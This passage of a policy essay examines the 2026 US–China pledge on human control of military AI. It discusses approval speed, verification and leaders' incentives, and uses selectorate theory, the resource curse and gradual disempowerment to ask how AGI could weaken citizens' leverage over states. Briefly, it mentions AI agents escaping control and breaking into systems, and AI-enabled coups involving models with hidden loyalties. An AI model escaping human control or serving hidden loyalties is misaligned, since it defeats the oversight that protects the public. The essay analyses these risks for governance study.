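| Supervising | Watches and can call off an attack | Attacks unless somebody intervenes |
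| Approving the operation | Authorises an area, a period and a kind of target | Chooses and attacks targets within those limits |
| Setting standing orders | Decides months ahead how to respond to an attack | Judges that an attack has begun, and responds |

All four could satisfy a promise that no major operation starts without human involvement. Even the last might, because somebody signed the orders, but it would let a machine start a war by misreading a radar signal. Most people would expect such a promise to rule that out.

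Existing American policy is similarly flexible. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in autonomous weapons, without requiring a person to approve each attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that the governments would also have to decide what "major" means. The term is hardest to define for cyber operations. An agent that secretly enters a port's control system has no visible effect at first, but the intrusion may disable the port on the first day of a future war.

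### What speed does to control

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide and act faster than an opponent. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI's recommendations unless their governments define which decisions people must make.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets an hour, five of them mistakes, and one officer must approve each. With 36 seconds per target, the officer catches one of the five mistakes. With ten minutes per target, the officer would catch four. A person approves every strike in both cases, but the faster review leads to four wrongful attacks per 100 targets, compared with one for the slower review.

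Spending ten minutes on every target would take about 17 officers. An army can keep real control by training those officers or by attacking fewer targets. It may do so willingly in a quiet month, but will find it much harder if the enemy has stopped checking its targets and is attacking six times as fast.

This mistake predates modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft that their equipment had misidentified as missiles, killing both aircrews. The soldiers operating the batteries had authority over the weapon, but they had only seconds to decide and little information beyond what the equipment showed them.

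Washington is preparing to use more of these systems. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human accountability and soldiers' skills have not passed. Earlier in the year Hegseth refused to let Anthropic write a ban on lethal autonomous warfare into its contract. His refusal suggests that the Pentagon would want the limit in the Shenzhen pledge to be loose, though it is compatible with the pledge, because a government may accept a limit from another government that it won't accept from a supplier.

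### Whether anyone could check

It is harder to check whether a person approves an attack than to count missiles or photograph data centres by satellite. Approval depends on software and orders, both secret, and a drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that doesn't. A state could show inspectors a system with an approval step and remove the step in an update that night. Records of who approved what would help after an incident, but the state that keeps them can forge them. Inspectors who see an army behave well in a peacetime exercise learn little about what it will do once it is losing.

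An unverified promise can still hold if each side would want to keep it whatever the other did. That is probably true of a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. A president or party leader does not want a machine to make a decision that could destroy the country, and submarines that survive a first strike greatly reduce the need to respond within minutes. That incentive is much weaker in air defence, drone warfare and cyber operations, where a delay of seconds can lose the engagement. The narrow promise of 2024 may therefore be more reliable than the broad one of 2026, though no one can verify either.

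Governments could make the broader pledge more useful even before they find a way to verify it. They could tell each other which systems may fire without approval, agree to keep those systems away from contested borders, and explain accidents quickly. Liao wants both sides to work out concrete scenarios in which an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officers from both countries could do this together without revealing any code.

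### The view from ahead and from behind

Trump himself explained his position by citing the race, telling reporters in November, "Whoever wins SI wins." Bessent added that the United States had to stay ahead because the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models was a better American model.

This explains why Trump won't slow down alone, but it is a weaker explanation of why he hasn't proposed a mutual slowdown, which would preserve an American lead. If the lead is a year, American developers could pause by themselves for a few months and still be ahead. Trump may doubt that China would be telling the truth if it said it had stopped, or that officials could measure the lead well enough to risk any of it. Each month of the lead is also more valuable when AI speeds up AI research. Or he may believe that the danger is small, as his use of the word "hoax" suggests, in which case he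 would see a pause as a delay with no benefit.

For Xi, a formal freeze would mean accepting second place, while an unlimited race favours the United States, which has more advanced chips. A general call for human control avoids both. It makes China look responsible without restricting its developers, and might encourage Americans who want to slow their own companies. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), on the May summit, described Beijing as trying to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. Talks on AI serve that purpose even if they produce no agreement. In Shenzhen, two days after a new American rule on chips, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport and hugged him in public. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero called Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain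 chip row*.

Xi also has his own reason to dislike uncontrolled AI, since a system that escapes human control also escapes the Communist Party's control. The Party has already restricted AI companions, partly because it fears influence it can't see. Xi's phrase leaves open which humans should be in control, so a dissident in Shanghai and a member of the Politburo could both endorse it while wanting opposite things.

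### Money

Trump's remark about "trillions of dollars of value" suggests that he sees regulation partly as a threat to the stock market and investment. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, he also urged communities to accept data centres and said he would stop American companies from building them abroad. China's leaders face similar pressure in a weaker economy, since they are counting on AI to raise productivity.

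Donor influence does not fully explain Trump's position. Musk put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife $50 million, most of it to Republicans. A president who depends on such donors has reason to listen to them, but Musk endorsed Amodei's essay and OpenAI said it agreed with it. If Trump had followed the largest donor or the leading laboratories, he might have been more open to a slowdown in September.

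The donors may not have fully wanted the slowdown they endorsed, since a company risks little by endorsing one that it expects the president to refuse. Andreessen's network, Leading the Future, campaigned throughout the year for light federal regulation, which is closer to what Trump delivered.

### American voters

Public opinion pushed the other way, though the polls measured several different worries.

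| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 2026 | Building an AI data centre in the respondent's own community | Seven in ten opposed it |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Whether AI will do society more harm or more good | Two thirds of voters expected more harm |
| Exit polling, November 2026 | How much AI and data centres mattered to the respondent's vote | 56 per cent chose "crucial" or "a major factor" |

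Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports the Gallup result, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports the 56 per cent figure. None of these questions was about slowing the development of frontier models. Someone can oppose a noisy data centre near their home and still want America to have the best AI. The last question also combines AI with data centres, and a voter who strongly favours AI could call the issue crucial.

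Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape important races. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records that favoured AI. This is weaker evidence of a backlash than it seems, because such records may have been common among House Republicans. If four fifths of them had such records, about 12 of any 15 losers would be expected to have them by chance. Voters were also angry about prices, corruption and Trump.

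The campaign groups' results are similarly hard to interpret. Leading the Future won with 41 of its 48 candidates, against 10 of 17 for Public First, a group that wants stricter regulation and is partly funded by Amodei. But Leading the Future spread its money over many safe seats and lost most of its competitive races. Its allies spent millions on the South Carolina senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Her opponent had attacked her as a friend of data centres.

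Trump announced the joint guardrails 17 days after the election, so he may have drawn a lesson from it. He also had other reasons. Technology outages had grown serious enough for him to replace the White House cyber director, and officials had been preparing the dialogue since September. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times he thought the defeat had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

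The election may matter more from January, when the new Congress sits. Some Democrats want to go much further than the president. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Yet in Newsweek's ratings, the average Republican and Democratic lawmakers are close together on AI safety and regulation, and far apart only on data centres. A new majority is therefore more likely to make data centres harder to build than to legislate a pause, and Trump could veto either measure. That majority would object less to a safety agreement with Beijing than to more chip sales.

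### Incentives or only communication

On the sceptical reading, the two governments have agreed to talk while they continue to race. Nothing in the dialogue, the channel or the accord limits how fast anyone trains a model. Coming first is still worth as much as it was in August, no one can verify whether others are holding back, and a company or country that rushes faces no penalty.

A channel may not improve communication when it is most needed. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that had deliberately attacked a power grid would also have a strong reason to use the channel to call the attack an accident. Its claim would be believable only if it also gave up something valuable or provided something useful, such as the technical details needed to stop the agent.

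Better communication could even encourage racing. In the race model's earlier example, a country prefers to race whatever its rival does once the harm from haste falls below 12. Suppose the harm is 15, of which 4 is the risk that a misunderstanding turns an accident into a war. A perfect communication channel would cut the harm to 11 and remove the reason for mutual restraint. But if the countries were going to race anyway, each would get 59 from the race instead of 55. The channel is worth having unless it removes a real chance of restraint, and in 2026 that chance looked small.

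Mutual restraint fails if only one government thinks that haste is dangerous. On a hopeful reading, the planned exchange on testing could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. If American testers showed Chinese officials how an agent had escaped, and saw similar evidence in return, both presidents would have a reason to worry that came from their own experts. Regular meetings would also give each side officials who knew whom to call on the other. Participants in RAND's simulated crisis meetings had wanted such a contact set up in advance.

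Trump's shift gives this reading some support. Within months, he went from dismissing the danger to telling reporters that the technology might be "too super", and he now says he wants some rules. This may only be a change of tone. The next serious break-in by an AI agent will be a better test than the Miami summit, because it will show whether the government whose company lost control of the agent promptly tells the other government, and whether the other government believes it.

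## What happens to leaders' incentives when they need citizens less

In 2026, Trump and Xi both had to consider what their citizens would put up with. Voters had just taken Congress from Trump's party, and China's leaders feared unemployment among graduates. More basically, governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AGI could do most of this, leaders would lose some of their practical reasons to keep people prosperous and free.

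Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose its influence as people become less needed, even if no machine rebels. People have some deliberate control over governments and markets through voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because they are needed. A government that lets its workers fall ill or its soldiers go hungry soon becomes poorer and weaker. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this second kind of influence because no society has ever been without it.

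### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American economic output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to labour. Firms make what ordinary people want because those people have wages to spend. If AI did ordinary people's work, firms would increasingly cater to the AI's owners instead.

A company that kept its staff out of loyalty, rather than replacing them with AI, would lose business to competitors that automated. Governments add to this pressure by taxing wages and regulating employment while placing few similar burdens on AI. A student who thinks AI will soon do accountants' work also has less reason to study accountancy, and the resulting shortage of good accountants gives firms another reason to automate.

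In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything. A finance minister watching average earnings might therefore see little sign of trouble until quite late.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on dividends or state payments but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. The severe outcome can happen only if governments allow it, so it depends on what happens to the state.

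### The state

A government that depends on income tax has a reason to educate its taxpayers. A ruler needs soldiers to obey an order to fire on a crowd, and some may refuse because their families are in it. Officials can also delay or soften a cruel rule. AI could replace taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and help police find protesters before they gather.

Fear of rivals makes it harder for a leader to refuse these changes. A country that insisted on human soldiers and clerks might have a slower army and a more expensive government than its neighbours. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states will lose their incentive to invest in people as AGI replaces human labour. They draw a parallel with ancient weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron was common enough to arm large armies, and power then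 spread and economic inequality fell. AGI would resemble bronze if military strength came to depend on a few data centres, and iron if useful models ran on cheap hardware.

### Culture

Ideas have always spread through people. Harmful ideas could still spread widely, but a belief that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, so ideas may come to spread because they suit those systems.

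Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney became famous because people found it entertaining, so the example is better evidence that machines can help an idea spread than that they can replace its human audience. Their argument about culture is less developed than their arguments about work and taxes.

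### How each can weaken the others

Kulveit and colleagues warn that when people lose influence in one area, trying to protect themselves through another can move the problem instead of solving it. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, citizens depend on the state instead of employers, while the state no longer depends on them. If the state protects people from manipulative AI, it gains more say over what they read and hear. China's rules on human-like AI, for example, combine protection from dependence with political censorship. Giving voters more direct power would give whoever shapes their opinions more influence over policy.

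Companies can also turn profits into political influence, as tobacco firms did for decades. AI companies that profit from replacing workers could fund campaigns against limits on doing so, and then have more money for the next campaign.

This shows that the losses could reinforce one another, but not that they must. Kulveit and colleagues say that the links between economy, state and culture favour neither good nor bad outcomes. Through the same links, angry voters could restrain companies, or a culture that valued human work could make automation unpopular. Much depends on whether people act while they still have influence.

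### Whom a leader has to please

Selectorate theory, which explains how leaders stay in power, describes these incentives more exactly. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) assume that leaders want above all to keep office. The selectorate, S, is everybody with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the number of supporters the leader needs to stay in office, which may be a few generals in a dictatorship and many millions of voters in a large democracy.

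Leaders can reward supporters privately, with contracts or bribes, or provide public goods that benefit everybody, such as sound courts and national defence. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person. If the leader needs fewer than 50 supporters, they would prefer to split the cash, because each would get more than $20. Ten supporters would get $100 each, but 100 would get only $10 each and would prefer the public good.

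A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate also makes supporters loyal. A supporter who helps a challenger win has only a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition. If the coalition has ten members and the selectorate has 1,000, that chance is 1 per cent, so even an unhappy general may stay loyal.

Leaders' incentives also depend on where their revenue comes from. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, compare taxes on people's work with revenue that needs little from them, such as oil income and foreign aid. A free press and the right to meet make workers more productive but also help them organise a revolt. A ruler who suppresses these freedoms loses revenue if it comes from taxes on work, but not if it comes from oil.

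AI could have the same effect as oil. To extend the example with invented figures, suppose the leader can spend $300 of the $1,000 on schools and open communications, which are worth $6 to each person. If the government taxes workers, their higher earnings bring in another $500, but if it taxes AI, the spending brings in no extra revenue. The leader divides whatever is left among the supporters.

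| What each supporter receives | 10 supporters needed | 100 supporters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cash only, no schools | $100 | $10 |
| Schools, with revenue from workers | $126 | $18 |
| Schools, with revenue from AI | $76 | $13 |

A ruler who needs ten supporters pays for schools while workers provide the revenue, because $126 with schools is better than $100 without them. Once AI provides the revenue, that ruler closes the schools. A ruler who needs 100 supporters keeps them open whether the revenue comes from workers or AI.

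AI might also reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs, by replacing soldiers and officials. In this example, the schools close only when the leader needs few people for money and few for support. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore more worrying for dictatorships than for democracies, where election law keeps the number of necessary supporters high as long as leaders obey it.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks argues, against the theory, that members of a small coalition often have power of their own and may survive the ruler's fall. With AGI, one such member might be the head of the company whose models run the army. That person would be much harder to replace than a general.

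### The resource curse

Countries rich in oil or minerals are the nearest thing to a test of how leaders behave when they need citizens less. Many have slow growth, corruption and long-ruling dictators, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is the same problem with AI as the resource. They expect it to be worse, because AI keeps improving, doesn't run out, and could replace the people oil states still need.

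Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that extra non-tax revenue worth 10 per cent of national output roughly halved the risk that a leader with a small coalition would lose office. A similar increase in oil income cut the risk by about a fifth, but the oil effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis also included aid. Leaders with large coalitions got no detectable benefit from either non-tax revenue or oil.

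Critics doubt that oil causes autocracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argue that comparing countries can make the effects of older differences look like effects of oil. Weak institutions, for example, might have kept a country both autocratic and dependent on oil. When they followed countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, they found no systematic tendency for oil to make countries more autocratic. Andersen and Ross replied that the harm appears mainly after the 1970s, when governments took over much of the oil income that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, the political effect of AI will depend on whether governments or companies collect the profits.

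The effect of resource wealth also varies by region. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research finding that oil-rich Latin American countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours. Dictators with similar resources have also behaved very differently. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. One explanation is that Gulf rulers faced credible threats of revolt and built welfare states to prevent one. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would have the same effect on a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones.

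Norway is the best-known exception. It gets about 30 per cent of state revenue from oil and invests its oil income in a national fund. The fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in about 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Its government still gets most of its revenue from other sources and needs Norwegians to work and serve in the army. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can share a windfall well, but not that it would keep doing so if it no longer needed its people.

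### Too much state, or too little

A government that depends less on its citizens won't necessarily be stronger, because others may get AGI too. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that freedom survives in a "narrow corridor", where the state and society are each strong enough to check the other. A "despotic Leviathan" is a state that has escaped society's control, and an "absent Leviathan" is one too weak to keep order. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives China after 1949 as an example of the first and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an example of the second.

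Bullock and colleagues think AGI could either strengthen a state's control over its citizens or weaken it. Officials could use it to watch everybody and enforce every rule. But if companies, criminal groups or local movements gained similar abilities, people might stop relying on the state and eventually stop obeying it. These changes could begin with individual decisions. For example, software may reject thousands of benefits forms that arrive a day late, which an officer could have forgiven. The changes could also come from reorganising whole agencies around AI, or from changing how citizens tell the government what they want.

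Spreading AGI widely makes tyranny harder but gives dangerous groups more power, and concentrating it in government does the reverse. Bullock and colleagues suggest technology that protects privacy, human oversight within automated agencies, rules that officials can revise as AI changes, and new ways for citizens to take part. These measures could limit officials without giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities, though their success would depend on whether people outside the government could check that officials complied.

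### Why coups might become easier

Election law protects voters only if soldiers and officials refuse to help a leader who breaks it. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators now rely on other people to stay in power. The danger of an AI-enabled coup is greatest from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and one could happen even in an established democracy.

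If an illegal order needs 20 officers to cooperate, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, there is a 12 per cent chance that all of them will. If it needs three, the chance is 73 per cent. An ambitious leader who would not give the order in the first case might be tempted to in the second.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for hidden loyalties to particular people, and share advanced systems with several organisations so that no small group has sole access. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

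Having several AI suppliers protects the public from one company with secret ambitions, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace a company that objects to how its models are used. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers in 2026 after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use of its models. The public would therefore be better protected if the law required every military AI system to refuse clearly illegal orders, as it requires soldiers to, though someone would still have to decide how the systems should recognise such orders.

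### Reasons to expect less harm

Citizens of democracies would keep the legal power to dismiss their leaders even if they earned nothing. Retired people provide little labour, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while AI advisers wrote the laws and citizens understood less and less of what the government did. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they tend to assume uninterrupted technical progress. Voters might interrupt it, since American voters' hostility to data centres in 2026 suggests that anger can build long before voters lose their power.

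Governments could also spread ownership by giving people shares in AI companies or building a national fund. This would replace lost wages without making everyone depend on a yearly political decision, as long as the state respected their property. Alaska shows why this condition matters. The state has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could. Owners can also lose influence even if they keep their property. English landowners were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began, but they lost influence to entrepreneurs.

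Many leaders care about more than survival. They may want to be loved, to be remembered well or to act on religious or national beliefs. Selectorate theory deliberately leaves most of this out. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition removes generous leaders, but generosity might not cost much. Suppose AI multiplied a country's output by ten. Keeping consumption at today's level, about 70 per cent of current American output, would then take 7 per cent of the new total. If a ruthless rival of equal size reinvested everything and grew by 30 per cent a year, a country that reinvested the other 93 per cent might grow by 27.9 per cent. After 20 years the rival would be nearly 40 per cent larger. A country with nuclear weapons could probably tolerate that disadvantage. A leader would have more reason to cut living standards if a small lead could bring permanent dominance.

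AI may also strengthen citizens. It can help a tenant challenge an eviction, or a journalist search a million pages of government spending records. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests fast enough to keep up with the systems around them. This help is most useful when citizens can choose their own assistant. A government that controls which models citizens may use can also limit what those models help them do.

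### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

The events of these two years are weak evidence for or against the central claim, because no government yet gets most of its revenue from AI or could run its army without people. They do show some of the pressures on leaders. China ordered the rapid spread of AI well before it had a policy on the resulting job losses, which fits the view that governments adopt AI first and protect people later. But it did eventually issue a policy, and its fear of unemployment suggests that even an unelected government still feels it needs its citizens' consent.

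The American evidence is mixed too. The Pentagon resisted a company's limits on military AI, but one court ruled against the Pentagon. Trump began to speak of guardrails after voters turned against his party in an election, though the election may not have been the reason. These events suggest that citizens and courts still matter while governments depend on human work, but they can't show what would happen once governments no longer do.

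Tracking where governments get their revenue would provide better evidence. In 2022 corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5 per cent of revenue in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests that a rise towards the shares that oil and mining provide elsewhere, from about 30 per cent in Norway to 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, would be a warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues would also measure AI's share of national output and how many important corporate decisions AI makes. If democracies maintained spending on schools and health as these figures rose, the pessimists' case would look much weaker. If that spending fell first in countries whose rulers need few supporters, that would strongly support selectorate theory.
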